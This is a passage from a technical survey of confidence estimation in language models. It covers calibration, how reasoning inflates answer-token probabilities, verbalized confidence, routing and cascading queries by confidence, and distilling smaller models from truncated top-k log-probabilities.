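Nakkiran and colleagues suggest why pretraining might produce calibrated models. If, on some set of questions, a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from those answers would lower the model's loss, the error that pretraining minimizes. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds all the adjustments that are easy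 to learn. To make such an adjustment, the model must predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed. Reinforcement learning maximizes a reward instead of minimizing this loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration.

More than 650 experiments tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy, using models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Each experiment sampled 50 replies per question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Assistant models were often overconfident.

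One version of Mistral-7B, post-trained only to imitate example replies, stayed fairly well calibrated. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies made its calibration significantly worse. This fits the theory, because imitation training uses the same loss as pretraining and preference training uses a different one.

Measurements from 2026 show how overconfident token probabilities can be. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, but its accuracy was 73.9%. Even if all its less confident answers were wrong, roughly one in seven of these near-certain answers must have been wrong too. (The accuracy is an average over tasks, so this is only approximate.)

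Post-training can also improve the probabilities if it is designed to. Decision-2.0-Vega-27B is a version of Qwen3.8-27B that returns probabilities over a list of options and writes no text. Its Brier score was 0.343, compared with 0.391 for the original, and its accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 70.2%.

### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

As the first section explains, a reasoning model's answer token can have a probability close to 1 because that probability is conditional on the reasoning before it. This happens whether or not the answer is right. The probability of answer a given the question x alone is an average over all the chains of reasoning r that the model might have written:

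$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains lead to A and 40% to B, and the final token of each has a probability of 0.99. Each reply then looks almost certain, but A's average probability across the chains is only about 0.6.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured this effect in open-weight models that answer questions about images. They compared two scores, the probability of the answer tokens and the agreement among ten sampled replies. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, with a prompt to reason, and in a version trained to reason. The values measure how well each score ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than random.

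| Task | Confidence score | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics | Answer probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Visual mathematics | Agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| General knowledge | Answer probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| General knowledge | Agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Expert-level questions | Answer probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
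| Expert-level questions | Agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| Pet breeds | Answer probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Pet breeds | Agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

The answer probability was the better score on all four tasks without reasoning, but agreement was better on all four with reasoning. Even then, both scores did poorly on pet breed recognition, where reasoning did not improve accuracy.

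To find the cause of the inflated confidence, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 general-knowledge questions on which the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer. They masked every mention and recalculated the answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Reasoning length doesn't explain the inflated confidence, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

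Text-only models show a similar pattern. When Chen and colleagues allowed Qwen3.8-27B up to 2,048 reasoning tokens per question, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%. The gap between the two nearly doubled, and the Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. For questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that going from little reasoning to a lot raised the calibration error by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

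#### Sampling several replies

The share of sampled replies that give an answer estimates that answer's average probability over chains. This method requires no log-probabilities, so it works with any API that returns text, but the developer pays for every chain. Ten samples of a 1,000-token chain use about 10,000 output tokens. If the true share is 0.6, the standard error is 0.15 with ten samples and 0.07 with 50. The samples can run in parallel to limit the delay, and some methods stop early once the answers agree, as *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) notes.

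Agreement among a model's answers is not automatically calibrated either. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers agree completely but are all wrong. Agreement can also understate accuracy. When Nakkiran and colleagues had pretrained models reason through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often led the others by only a small margin, so the models appeared underconfident. Their theory would lead us to expect this, because a model can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem.

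The average over chains is also the wrong target for some uses. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a problem, estimated before it reasons, from the chance that a particular answer is right given the reasoning behind it. A developer choosing a model for a question needs the first estimate, while a user deciding whether to accept a finished answer needs the second. Good reasoning can justify more confidence than the average, but the answer token's probability rises just as readily after bad reasoning.

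### Asking the model for a number

A developer can ask the model how confident it is. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that this verbalized confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities for assistant models. It can still be overconfident. Across the 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy was 79%.

The direction of the error depended on how difficult the questions were. On logic questions from a law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time but stated an average confidence of 86%. On reading questions from a college admission test, it was right 93% of the time but stated an average confidence of 79%. Raising or lowering all its confidence figures would therefore make one of these two results worse.

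Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Stated confidence usually had a slightly lower calibration error, and token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. But the models explained their reasoning before answering, which inflates token probabilities, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that answer directly. Stated confidence is also coarser. On one set of questions, 91% of the confidence figures stated by non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities.

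#### Where the stated figure comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined whether the confidence a model states merely restates its token probabilities. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions without chain-of-thought reasoning. The evidence suggested that the model forms its confidence at the line break right after the answer, which comes before the request to state it.

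Copying the model's internal activity at this line break from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. With a short prompt, blocking the model's attention to the line break when it was about to state its confidence changed the stated figure in up to about 21% of cases. Blocking attention to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. The model therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as it has written it, and to retrieve that assessment later. Most of these results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

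Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while internal activity at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence thus contains information that the log-probabilities lack, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability.

### Stated confidence in judging tasks

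Hsiao (2026) argues in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that stated confidence has overtaken log-probabilities when recent models judge other texts. The study covers 18 models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, though not every test included every model. It uses three benchmarks: SummEval, which has expert ratings of news summaries; HelpSteer2, which has ratings of assistant replies; and AggreFact, where the task is to judge whether a source supports a claim.

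Hsiao compared G-Eval, which uses log-probabilities to obtain a score, with three prompts that asked the model for "True" or "False" and a confidence from 0 to 100. The baseline prompt included only a guide to what the confidence figures mean. The full prompt added a warning, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations", and told the model to argue for both answers before deciding. The third prompt kept the warning but replaced the debate with ordinary reasoning.

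The comparison with G-Eval used summaries and four models that returned log-probabilities: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Hsiao measured how well each score's ranking of the summaries matched the experts' ranking, and how much the match depended on the type of judgment. The experts agreed most on whether a summary was faithful to its source, less on its coherence, and least on whether it covered the important points. On the more subjective judgments, G-Eval's match with the experts weakened less than stated confidence's for the two older models, but more for the two newer ones. Stated confidence matched the experts' ratings better with each newer model, even with the baseline prompt, while G-Eval's match went up and down.

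The calibration errors come from a separate test on 2,700 AggreFact claims. They cover only the prompts for stated confidence, so they don't show whether stated confidence is better calibrated than log-probabilities. Hsiao used bins with equal numbers of answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false claims.

| Model | Error with baseline prompt | Error with warning only | Error with full recipe | Change in balanced accuracy, full recipe (points) |
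|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.1% | -1.1 |
| o1 | 11.0% | 7.4% | 5.8% | -1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% | -2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% | -1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 12.9% | 13.5% | -2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.8% | 7.6% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 7.1% | 9.1% | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 3.3% | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% | +1.2 |
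| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.9% | 11.2% | -0.3 |

The recipe reduced every model's calibration error. It lowered the accuracy of the five older models, at the top of the table, but not of the newer models as a group. Hsiao takes this as a sign that newer models can follow more elaborate judging prompts without losing accuracy, and thinks this explains the reversal.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the warning. The debate mainly led some models to use more of the confidence scale. It barely changed the error, and adding it to the warning made calibration worse for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The newer models were not better calibrated overall, with an average error of 7.9% under the full recipe, compared with 6.7% for the older ones.

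The evidence for a reversal is limited to four GPT models and three types of judgment, so each model's sensitivity to subjectivity is estimated from a line fitted to only three points. Hsiao did not give G-Eval the warning or the debate, or try to improve it in other ways. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also returned at most five log-probabilities per token instead of 20, so some ratings may have been missing from their lists. All the tasks involve judging a text, and the results may not apply to questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics or code.

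Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with older models. They combined the certainty score described above with a check on whether the model's explanations stayed consistent when it assumed a claim was true and then assumed it was false. On scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had a calibration error of 23.5%, compared with 12.9% for the combined score. For GPT-4o-mini, on claims that require several steps to check, the errors were 39.4% and 20.8%. The combined score also needs several extra replies per claim, so log-probabilities account for only part of the improvement.

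Chen and colleagues' benchmark also tested OpenAI's Decisions API, which uses GPT-6 Luna to return a probability for each of the developer's options. The API had a Brier score of 0.424, while GPT-6 Luna scored 0.461 when it wrote out its own probabilities (lower is better). The written answers were right more often, 71.2% of the time compared with 68.6% for the API. Much of that difference came from subjective judgments, where the API was right only 38.3% of the time and the written answers 69.0%. The API's figures may not be raw token probabilities, but they suggest that a recent model can still provide better probabilities than the ones it writes down.

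## Routing queries by confidence

Developers can use a confidence score to save money. In a cascade, a small, cheap model answers every query first, and the system computes a score for the answer, for example from the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the score reaches a threshold, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the system defers the query by discarding the answer and sending the query to a larger, more expensive model.

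Every query pays for the small model, and deferred queries pay for both. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, write the average cost per query as

$$C = c_1 + r\,c_2$$

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two models and r is the share of queries deferred.

A router chooses a model before any model answers. RouteLLM, for example, uses the query to estimate the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one, as *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) explains. Excluding the cost of the router, the average cost is (1 - r)c₁ + rc₂, because each query runs on only one of the two models. But a router has less information than a cascade, which can use the small model's answer to decide. Some systems combine the two methods. In *RouteNLP* (2026), a router picks the first model, and the query moves up to the next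 one if the answer looks too uncertain.

Suppose the small model costs 1 per query and is 80% accurate, while the large one costs 20 and is 90% accurate. If the small model defers 30% of queries to the large one, the average cost per query is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.

| Policy | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 1 | 80% |
| Large model only | 20 | 90% |
| Cascade that defers 30% at random | 7 | 83% |
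| Cascade that defers the least confident 30% | 7 | 88.4% |

The last row is based on assumed accuracies of 92% for the small model on the 70% of queries it keeps and 80% for the large model on the harder 30% it receives. Overall accuracy is then 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 80 = 88.4%. The small model would have answered only 52% of the deferred queries correctly, so using the large model raises accuracy on them by 28 points. A router that made the same choices would cost 6.7.

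A cascade costs less than sending every query to the large model only if c₁ < (1 - r)c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs per query of the small and large models and r is the fraction of queries deferred to the large model. If half the queries are deferred, the large model must cost more than twice as much as the small one for the cascade to save money.

### Ranking matters more than calibration

If a developer sets the threshold to defer a fixed share of queries, only the order of the scores matters. A small model might give all its answers probabilities between 0.98 and 1, even though a fifth of them are wrong. The model is badly overconfident, but the cascade still works well if most of the wrong answers are at the lower end of that range. If every answer has the same score, deferral is no better than random, even if the calibration error is zero.

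Extreme overconfidence can still cause practical problems. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, 87% of Gemma-4-31B's answers had a probability of at least 0.999. To defer 30% of the questions, a developer would have to rank some of these answers, and rounding to three decimals would turn many of them into ties.

Calibrated scores help a developer choose the threshold by letting them predict how many errors will get through. *UCCI* (2026) combines the margins between likely tokens into an uncertainty score and converts it into an error probability with isotonic regression. This method fits a curve that never falls, so it corrects the values without reversing the order of any two answers. The calibration error on the paper's workload was 0.03.

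*RouteNLP* sets its thresholds using 500 examples for each task and model tier. It aims to let poor answers pass the threshold on at most 5% of queries, and it measured a rate of 4.2% (95% interval 2.5% to 6.6%). However, its stated rule sets the threshold so that about 95% of good answers pass, which does not limit how many poor answers pass. The measured rate is therefore better evidence than the theoretical guarantee, though that rate may not hold if the queries change.

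### When a confidence threshold fails

Low confidence suggests that the small model is wrong, but deferring helps only if the large model is more likely to be right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule is to defer a query x when

$$P(\text{large model right} \mid x) - P(\text{small model right} \mid x) > c$$

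where c is the cost of calling the large model, expressed as a loss of accuracy. A confidence threshold estimates only the second probability. It can still be optimal if ranking queries by that probability gives the same order as ranking them by the difference. This is the case, for instance, when the large model is equally likely to be right on every query.

Suppose the small model has a 50% chance of answering query A correctly and a 30% chance on query B, while the large model's chances are 90% on A and 30% on B. A confidence threshold defers B to the large model before A, even though only deferring A would improve the chance of a correct answer, by 40 percentage points.

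Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated three cases of this kind with image classifiers. In one, the larger model was a specialist trained mostly on dogs, and the threshold sent it images of other things that the smaller model was uncertain about. In another, some classes had random labels, so neither model could do better than chance on them. In the third, some classes were rare in training but common in the test, and the larger model classified those more accurately.

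The remedy was a small network that used the first model's probabilities to predict the benefit of deferring. It did better than a confidence threshold in all three cases, though it could overfit its training examples. When both models were generalists and the labels were clean, it offered little or no advantage.

The benefit of deferring to a larger model also depends on the type of question. Chen and colleagues' benchmark compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options. Opus was 16.5 points more accurate than Jev on questions about structured data, but only 2.4 points more accurate on batch-processing questions. Deferring a structured-data question would therefore help more on average, even though Jev was right on 78.7% of those questions and 75.3% of the batch-processing ones. On safety questions, Jev was slightly more accurate than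 Opus.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, point out that both models get easy questions right and very hard ones wrong, so deferral helps most on questions in between. Always deferring the hardest questions first therefore wastes money on questions that neither model can answer.

Deferring more queries can lower accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested three-model cascades on several types of hallucination. For three types, accuracy peaked when the first model deferred 20% to 30% of cases. For another type, the cascade was less accurate than its strongest model alone at every deferral rate tested.

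### Length effects in longer answers

For longer answers, a cascade can use the product of the token probabilities (or the sum of their logarithms), the length-adjusted average, or the lowest probability of any token. The previous section describes the first two. Each score can lead the cascade to defer a different answer, as in this invented example.

| Answer | Product | Average | Lowest token |
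|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens at 0.80 each | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 19 tokens at 0.99 and a year at 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 60 tokens at 0.97 each | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Ranking answers by the product of their token probabilities defers the 60-token answer first, simply because it is long. Ranking by the average defers the shortest answer first. Only the lowest token probability identifies the doubtful year.

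Gupta and colleagues found the same biases in French-to-English translation with FLAN-T5, a family of open-weight models from Google. The sum deferred too many long outputs and the average too many short ones. The models were usually least certain about the first few tokens, which may explain why short outputs had low averages. Length was somewhat useful, since the longest translations were often repetitive and good candidates for deferral, but the sum gave it too much weight.

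Quantiles preserve more detail. If the token log-probabilities are sorted from lowest to highest, the 0 quantile is the lowest value and the 0.8 quantile is the value 80% of the way up the list. In the translations, the 0 quantile picked out repetitions and unknown characters, while the 0.8 quantile picked out short outputs in which even the more predictable tokens were uncertain.

No single quantile worked best everywhere, so Gupta and colleagues trained a small network on several quantiles plus the sum and the average. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the network learned to predict when the small model would be wrong and the large one right. The table compares some results for a cascade from FLAN-T5 Base to FLAN-T5 Large with random deferral, using quality averaged over all deferral rates.

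| Task | Sum | Average | Lowest token | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | -13.1% | +3.6% | -13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | -2.6% | -0.3% | -2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8% | -1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | -5.2% | +7.1% | -9.7% | +5.2% |

The learned rule was the most consistent, though the plain sum did better on Swahili. The percentages for trivia look large partly because both models rarely answered those questions correctly. All these models are small by current standards, and Gupta and colleagues did not test how post-training them as assistants would affect the results.

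### Routing experiments

*Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight confidence scores on 14 datasets. Eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered first, and queries with low confidence scores went to Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o mini. The three best scores were perplexity (another form of the average log-probability) and two versions of a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity. Verbalized confidence was the worst. The length bias of the average log-probability probably mattered less here than in translation, because many of the datasets use multiple-choice or true/false questions.

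A 4-billion-parameter model called Danube nearly matched GPT-4o mini on the fifth of queries where Danube was most confident in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The distribution of confidence scores depended mainly on the small model and the type of score, and hardly at all on the dataset. A developer could therefore choose a threshold using other datasets and still send about the intended share of a new dataset's queries to the larger model.

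Hossen, Rahman and colleagues found in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) that the benefit of routing by confidence depends heavily on the task. They paired small and larger models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families and tested them in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answer labels. In the table, the AUC measures how well low confidence identifies errors that the larger model corrects, and 0.5 is chance. The gain compares deferring the least confident half of the queries to the larger model with deferring a random half.

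| Task | Average AUC | Gain in accuracy (points) | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 | 11% to 12% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 | 21% to 28% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.510 | -1.0 to 1.1 | 64% to 67% |

The small models were wrong on 63% to 86% of the knowledge and reasoning questions where they were most confident. A perfect choice of queries to defer would have raised accuracy from 20–25% to 33–36%, but the scores did not show which queries to choose.

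Deferring a quarter of queries cut computing time by 28% to 58% compared with using only the larger model, but deferring half cut it by only 1% to 32%. The larger models had only about two to four times as many parameters as the small ones, so running the small models took a substantial share of the total time. The cascade also sometimes deferred unusually long inputs, which take longer to process.

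A single threshold led to different deferral rates across languages, with gaps of up to 30 points for Qwen3 on reading comprehension. Deferring the same share of queries in each language removed this gap and changed overall accuracy by at most 0.7 points in any of the nine combinations of task and model family.

Pishehvar and colleagues tested agreement among ten sampled replies as a confidence score. They used the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 on 250 school mathematics problems, and let the models work through each problem before answering. Agreement identified the small model's errors with an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.647 for the average log-probability. For errors that the large model would correct, the AUCs were closer, at 0.734 for agreement and 0.648 for the average log-probability.

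Deferring the 56% of problems with the least agreement gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for random deferral and 48.4% for the large model alone. The cascade beat the large model because it kept the small model's correct answers to some problems that the large model would have gotten wrong. Both models had a limit of 256 tokens per reply, which may have lowered their accuracy.

However, drawing ten samples per query removed the savings. If the large model costs 12 times as much as the small one, ten samples and a 56% deferral rate cost 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per query, compared with 12 for the large model alone. Agreement among five samples identified the small model's errors just as well, and some five-sample settings matched or exceeded the large model's accuracy for 9.8 to 11.6 units.

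Pishehvar and colleagues also found that a good score may reflect only the difficulty of the question. On artificial arithmetic problems, agreement had an AUC of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, but counting digits and operations, which a router could do without calling any model, reached 0.839 and 0.830.

Measurements by Chen and colleagues indicate what a cascade might cost with current models, although they did not run one. Jev was 72.6% accurate and cost $0.052 per 1,000 requests, while Claude Opus 5.5 was 81.1% accurate and cost $10.38. Deferring 30% of requests from Jev to Opus would cost about $3.17 per 1,000, almost all of it for Opus. Choosing those requests at random would give an accuracy of about 75.2%, so a confidence score would have to beat that to be useful.

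### Access to log-probabilities in a cascade

A cascade takes its confidence score from the small model and needs only text from the large one. If the small model is open-weight, the developer can read its full distributions and internal activations, which is more than any top-k list provides. Removing log-probabilities from the strongest closed models therefore harms cascades less than it might seem.

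Restricted access to log-probabilities matters when both models in a two-stage cascade are closed, because the developer needs log-probabilities from the cheaper one. In a cascade of three or more models, every model except the last needs a confidence score, so the developer also needs log-probabilities from any closed model in the middle. The last model needs a score too if a person reviews its doubtful answers.

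Some learned deferral rules also need more than text from the large model. Two of the three training targets that Jitkrittum and colleagues tested use the large model's probabilities, while the third needs only a record of which model was right on each example. Gupta and colleagues improved their learned rule on most tasks by adding an internal vector from the large model, but a developer needs access to the model's weights to obtain that vector.

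Log-probabilities are also less useful if the small model reasons before it answers, because reasoning inflates the answer's probability. One solution is to measure confidence before any reasoning. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes CP-Router, which lists the answers that are plausible according to an ordinary model. The ordinary model answers the query if there is only one plausible answer, and a reasoning model answers it if there are several.

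#### Scores that need only text

A learned scorer can replace log-probabilities. FrugalGPT, an early cascade for commercial APIs, trains a separate model to decide whether to accept an answer based on the text of the query and the answer. This works with any API, but the developer needs examples of good and bad answers, and may need new ones when the task changes.

Another system, AutoMix, uses self-verification. It shows the small model a few examples of how to check an answer, then asks it to check its own. Because these checks are unreliable, AutoMix treats the result as a noisy signal when it decides whether to defer. Self-verification needs only the model's text output, but it adds at least one more call for every query, even easy ones.

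Providers have also begun to sell probabilities for fixed sets of answers. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) lists routing requests as one use. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the file-storage company Box uses the API to classify business documents and sends the less certain cases to human reviewers. In a test on only 30 insurance certificates, Box found that the Decisions API chose a route about five times as fast as the Responses API, with the same accuracy.

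A developer could also give the Decisions API a query and a small model's answer and ask for the probability that the answer is correct. Willison (2026) reports in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* that the API costs $0.10 per million input tokens, so checking 1,000 answers would cost about $0.10 if each check took 1,000 tokens. The check would be far from perfect, since the API answered only 67.3% of the questions about judging a model's output correctly in Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

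## Training a smaller model on partial distributions

A developer who uses a cascade pays for the large model every time the cascade defers a query, whereas distillation needs the large model only during training. The developer collects output from a large model, the teacher, and trains a smaller one, the student, to imitate the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text, from its full probability distributions, or from the partial distributions that a top-k API returns.

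### Text and soft labels as training targets

When only text is available, the student learns to predict each token of the teacher's replies. If the teacher wrote token x at some position, and the student gives token i a probability of q_i there, the loss at that position is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log q_x$$

A soft label replaces the single token with the teacher's distribution p:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

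This loss is lowest when q equals p. Minimizing it is the same as minimizing the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from p, because the two differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on q.

The text loss also equals the soft-label loss on average, because the teacher writes token i with probability p_i. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) makes the same point about whole replies, that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. This assumes that the teacher samples at a temperature of 1.

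Sampled tokens are a noisier training signal than soft labels. In the five-token example, a single draw usually gives A and sometimes B. Estimating A's probability of 0.654 with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 2,300 draws, and estimating E's probability to within a tenth of its value would take about 22,600. One soft label gives both probabilities exactly. Longer texts rarely repeat the same context, so a student trained on text usually gets one draw per context and has to average over similar contexts.

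Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that much of what a model has learned lies in the probabilities of its wrong answers. A classifier of handwritten digits might give one picture of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and the reverse for another picture. This shows which 2s look like 3s, but such tiny numbers barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the temperature T of both models during training. If s_i is the student's logit for token i, the gradient of the loss is

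$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{T}\big(q_i(T) - p_i(T)\big)$$

At high temperatures the difference in parentheses also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, so the whole gradient shrinks as 1/T². To compensate, Hinton and colleagues multiplied the soft-label loss by T² when combining it with the ordinary loss on correct labels. At very high temperatures, the student in effect learns to match the teacher's logits, apart from a constant added to all of them.

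On the digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 after training with soft labels at a temperature of 20. The large network made 67. In speech recognition, a model trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft labels. Ordinary training on all the data gave 58.9%. However, the teacher was trained on all the data, so its soft labels contained some information from the other 97%.

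High temperatures make a truncated list less useful. In the five-token example, the three tokens outside the top two hold 10.5% of the probability at temperature 1 and 26.7% at temperature 2.

### What a truncated list teaches

The simplest way to use a top-k list is to rescale its probabilities so that they sum to 1. With k = 2, the student's target for A rises from 0.654 to 0.731 and its target for B rises from 0.241 to 0.269, while its targets for C, D and E become 0. A student that matched these targets perfectly would never produce C, D or E, which together make up about a tenth of the teacher's samples.

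Leaving the values unscaled doesn't help. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, show that if the loss covers only the set K of listed tokens, the gradient for a listed token is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \Big(\sum_{j \in K} p_j\Big) q_i - p_i$$

This is zero when q_i equals p_i divided by the listed total. For A, that is 0.654/0.895, or 0.731 again. Either way, the student becomes overconfident in the listed tokens.

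Anshumann and colleagues compare this with other ways of handling the missing probability. One combines it into a single entry, which they call a ghost token, and trains the student to match the total. Another draws tokens at random from the teacher's full distribution and uses their frequencies as the target. The table shows the targets for the five-token example, using one possible set of ten draws for the sampling method.

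| Token | Teacher | Rescaled top 2 | Top 2 and a bucket | Ten random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.654 | 0.731 | 0.654 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.241 | 0.269 | 0.241 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.089 | 0 | Shares 0.105 with D and E | 0.1 |
| D | 0.012 | 0 | Shares 0.105 with C and E | 0 |
| E | 0.004 | 0 | Shares 0.105 with C and D | 0 |

The bucket gives A and B the right targets, and a top-k API returns everything needed to compute it. But the bucket doesn't specify how to divide the remaining probability among C, D and E. Training multiplies the student's probabilities for all three by the same factor, so a student that starts with them equally likely gets no signal that C should be about seven times as likely as D.

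Random draws from the larger model's distribution are unbiased. Any one set of draws misses most of the unlikely tokens, but over many positions each token appears in proportion to its probability. A top-k API can't supply such sets because each reply contains only one draw per position. The developer could repeat the request, but the replies soon diverge, so only positions near the beginning would get multiple draws for the same context.

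The developer can still use that one draw to correct the bias by keeping the listed probabilities and adding the written token to the target, with a weight of 1, whenever it falls outside the list. A hidden token is written with its true probability, so its average weight in the target is correct. However, this makes the target noisier, because E would be absent about 226 times out of 227 and have a weight of 1 the other time.

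#### Measured losses

Anshumann and colleagues trained students with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, using a 3-billion-parameter teacher. For each method, the table gives the student's loss on new text, where lower is better, and the share of the gap between no distillation and full distributions that the method closed.

| Training target | Tokens per position | Loss | Share of gap closed | Calibration error |
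|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1 | 2.81 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Top-k | 5 | 2.96 | -253% | 7.7% |
| Top-k | 25 | 2.82 | -21% | 3.2% |
| Top-k | 50 | 2.80 | 5% | 2.2% |
| Top-k | 300 | 2.76 | 77% | 1.5% |
| Top-k and a bucket | 50 | 2.77 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Top-k, remainder to the actual next token | 5 | 2.78 | 44% | 4.4% |
| Top-k, remainder to the actual next token | 20 | 2.76 | 73% | 2.3% |
| Random draws | 12 | 2.75 | About 100% | 0.8% |
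| Full distribution | All | 2.75 | 100% | 0.7% |

With 25 tokens or fewer, plain top-k training was worse than no distillation. OpenAI's limit of 20 falls in this range. Giving the leftover probability to the token that came next in the text removed most of the problem, even with 20 tokens. Spreading it evenly over the vocabulary instead fixed the calibration but raised the loss to 2.85.

The gradients show why random draws did so well. With 12 distinct tokens drawn per position, the student's update differed in direction by only 4 degrees from the update with full distributions. With the top 50 tokens, it differed by 48 degrees and was 1.8 times as large.

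Truncated soft labels can help a student on some tasks even while they damage its probabilities. A larger experiment trained 3-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens, with Llama-3-8B as the teacher. The student trained on the teacher's top 12 tokens had a higher loss than the one trained on text only (2.50 against 2.37), but it scored higher on a set of standard tests (56.6 against 55.6) and on the same kind of tests after instruction training (57.7 against 54.5). When a language model graded the students' written answers, the text-only student scored higher (60.2 against 58.0).

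The advantage of soft labels also shrank with more training. When Anshumann and colleagues trained the small student on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, its loss was 2.48 whether it trained on text only, random draws or full distributions. The students trained with soft labels still scored 1.2 points higher on the standard tests than the one trained on text only.

In these experiments, the researchers could read the teachers' full distributions, and the teachers scored existing web text. Chat APIs usually score only the model's own replies, which are more predictable than web text. At the first position of OpenAI's sample reply, for example, rescaling would hardly change the targets. Truncation probably does less harm on such predictable text, but a nearly certain soft label also gives the smaller model little information beyond the text.

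Even developers with full access to a model's distributions often truncate them. Anshumann and colleagues estimate that storing full distributions for a trillion tokens of Llama 3 output would take 128 petabytes. Collecting full distributions from a closed API would be harder still, since recovering just one took thousands of requests even when logit bias still affected the returned values.

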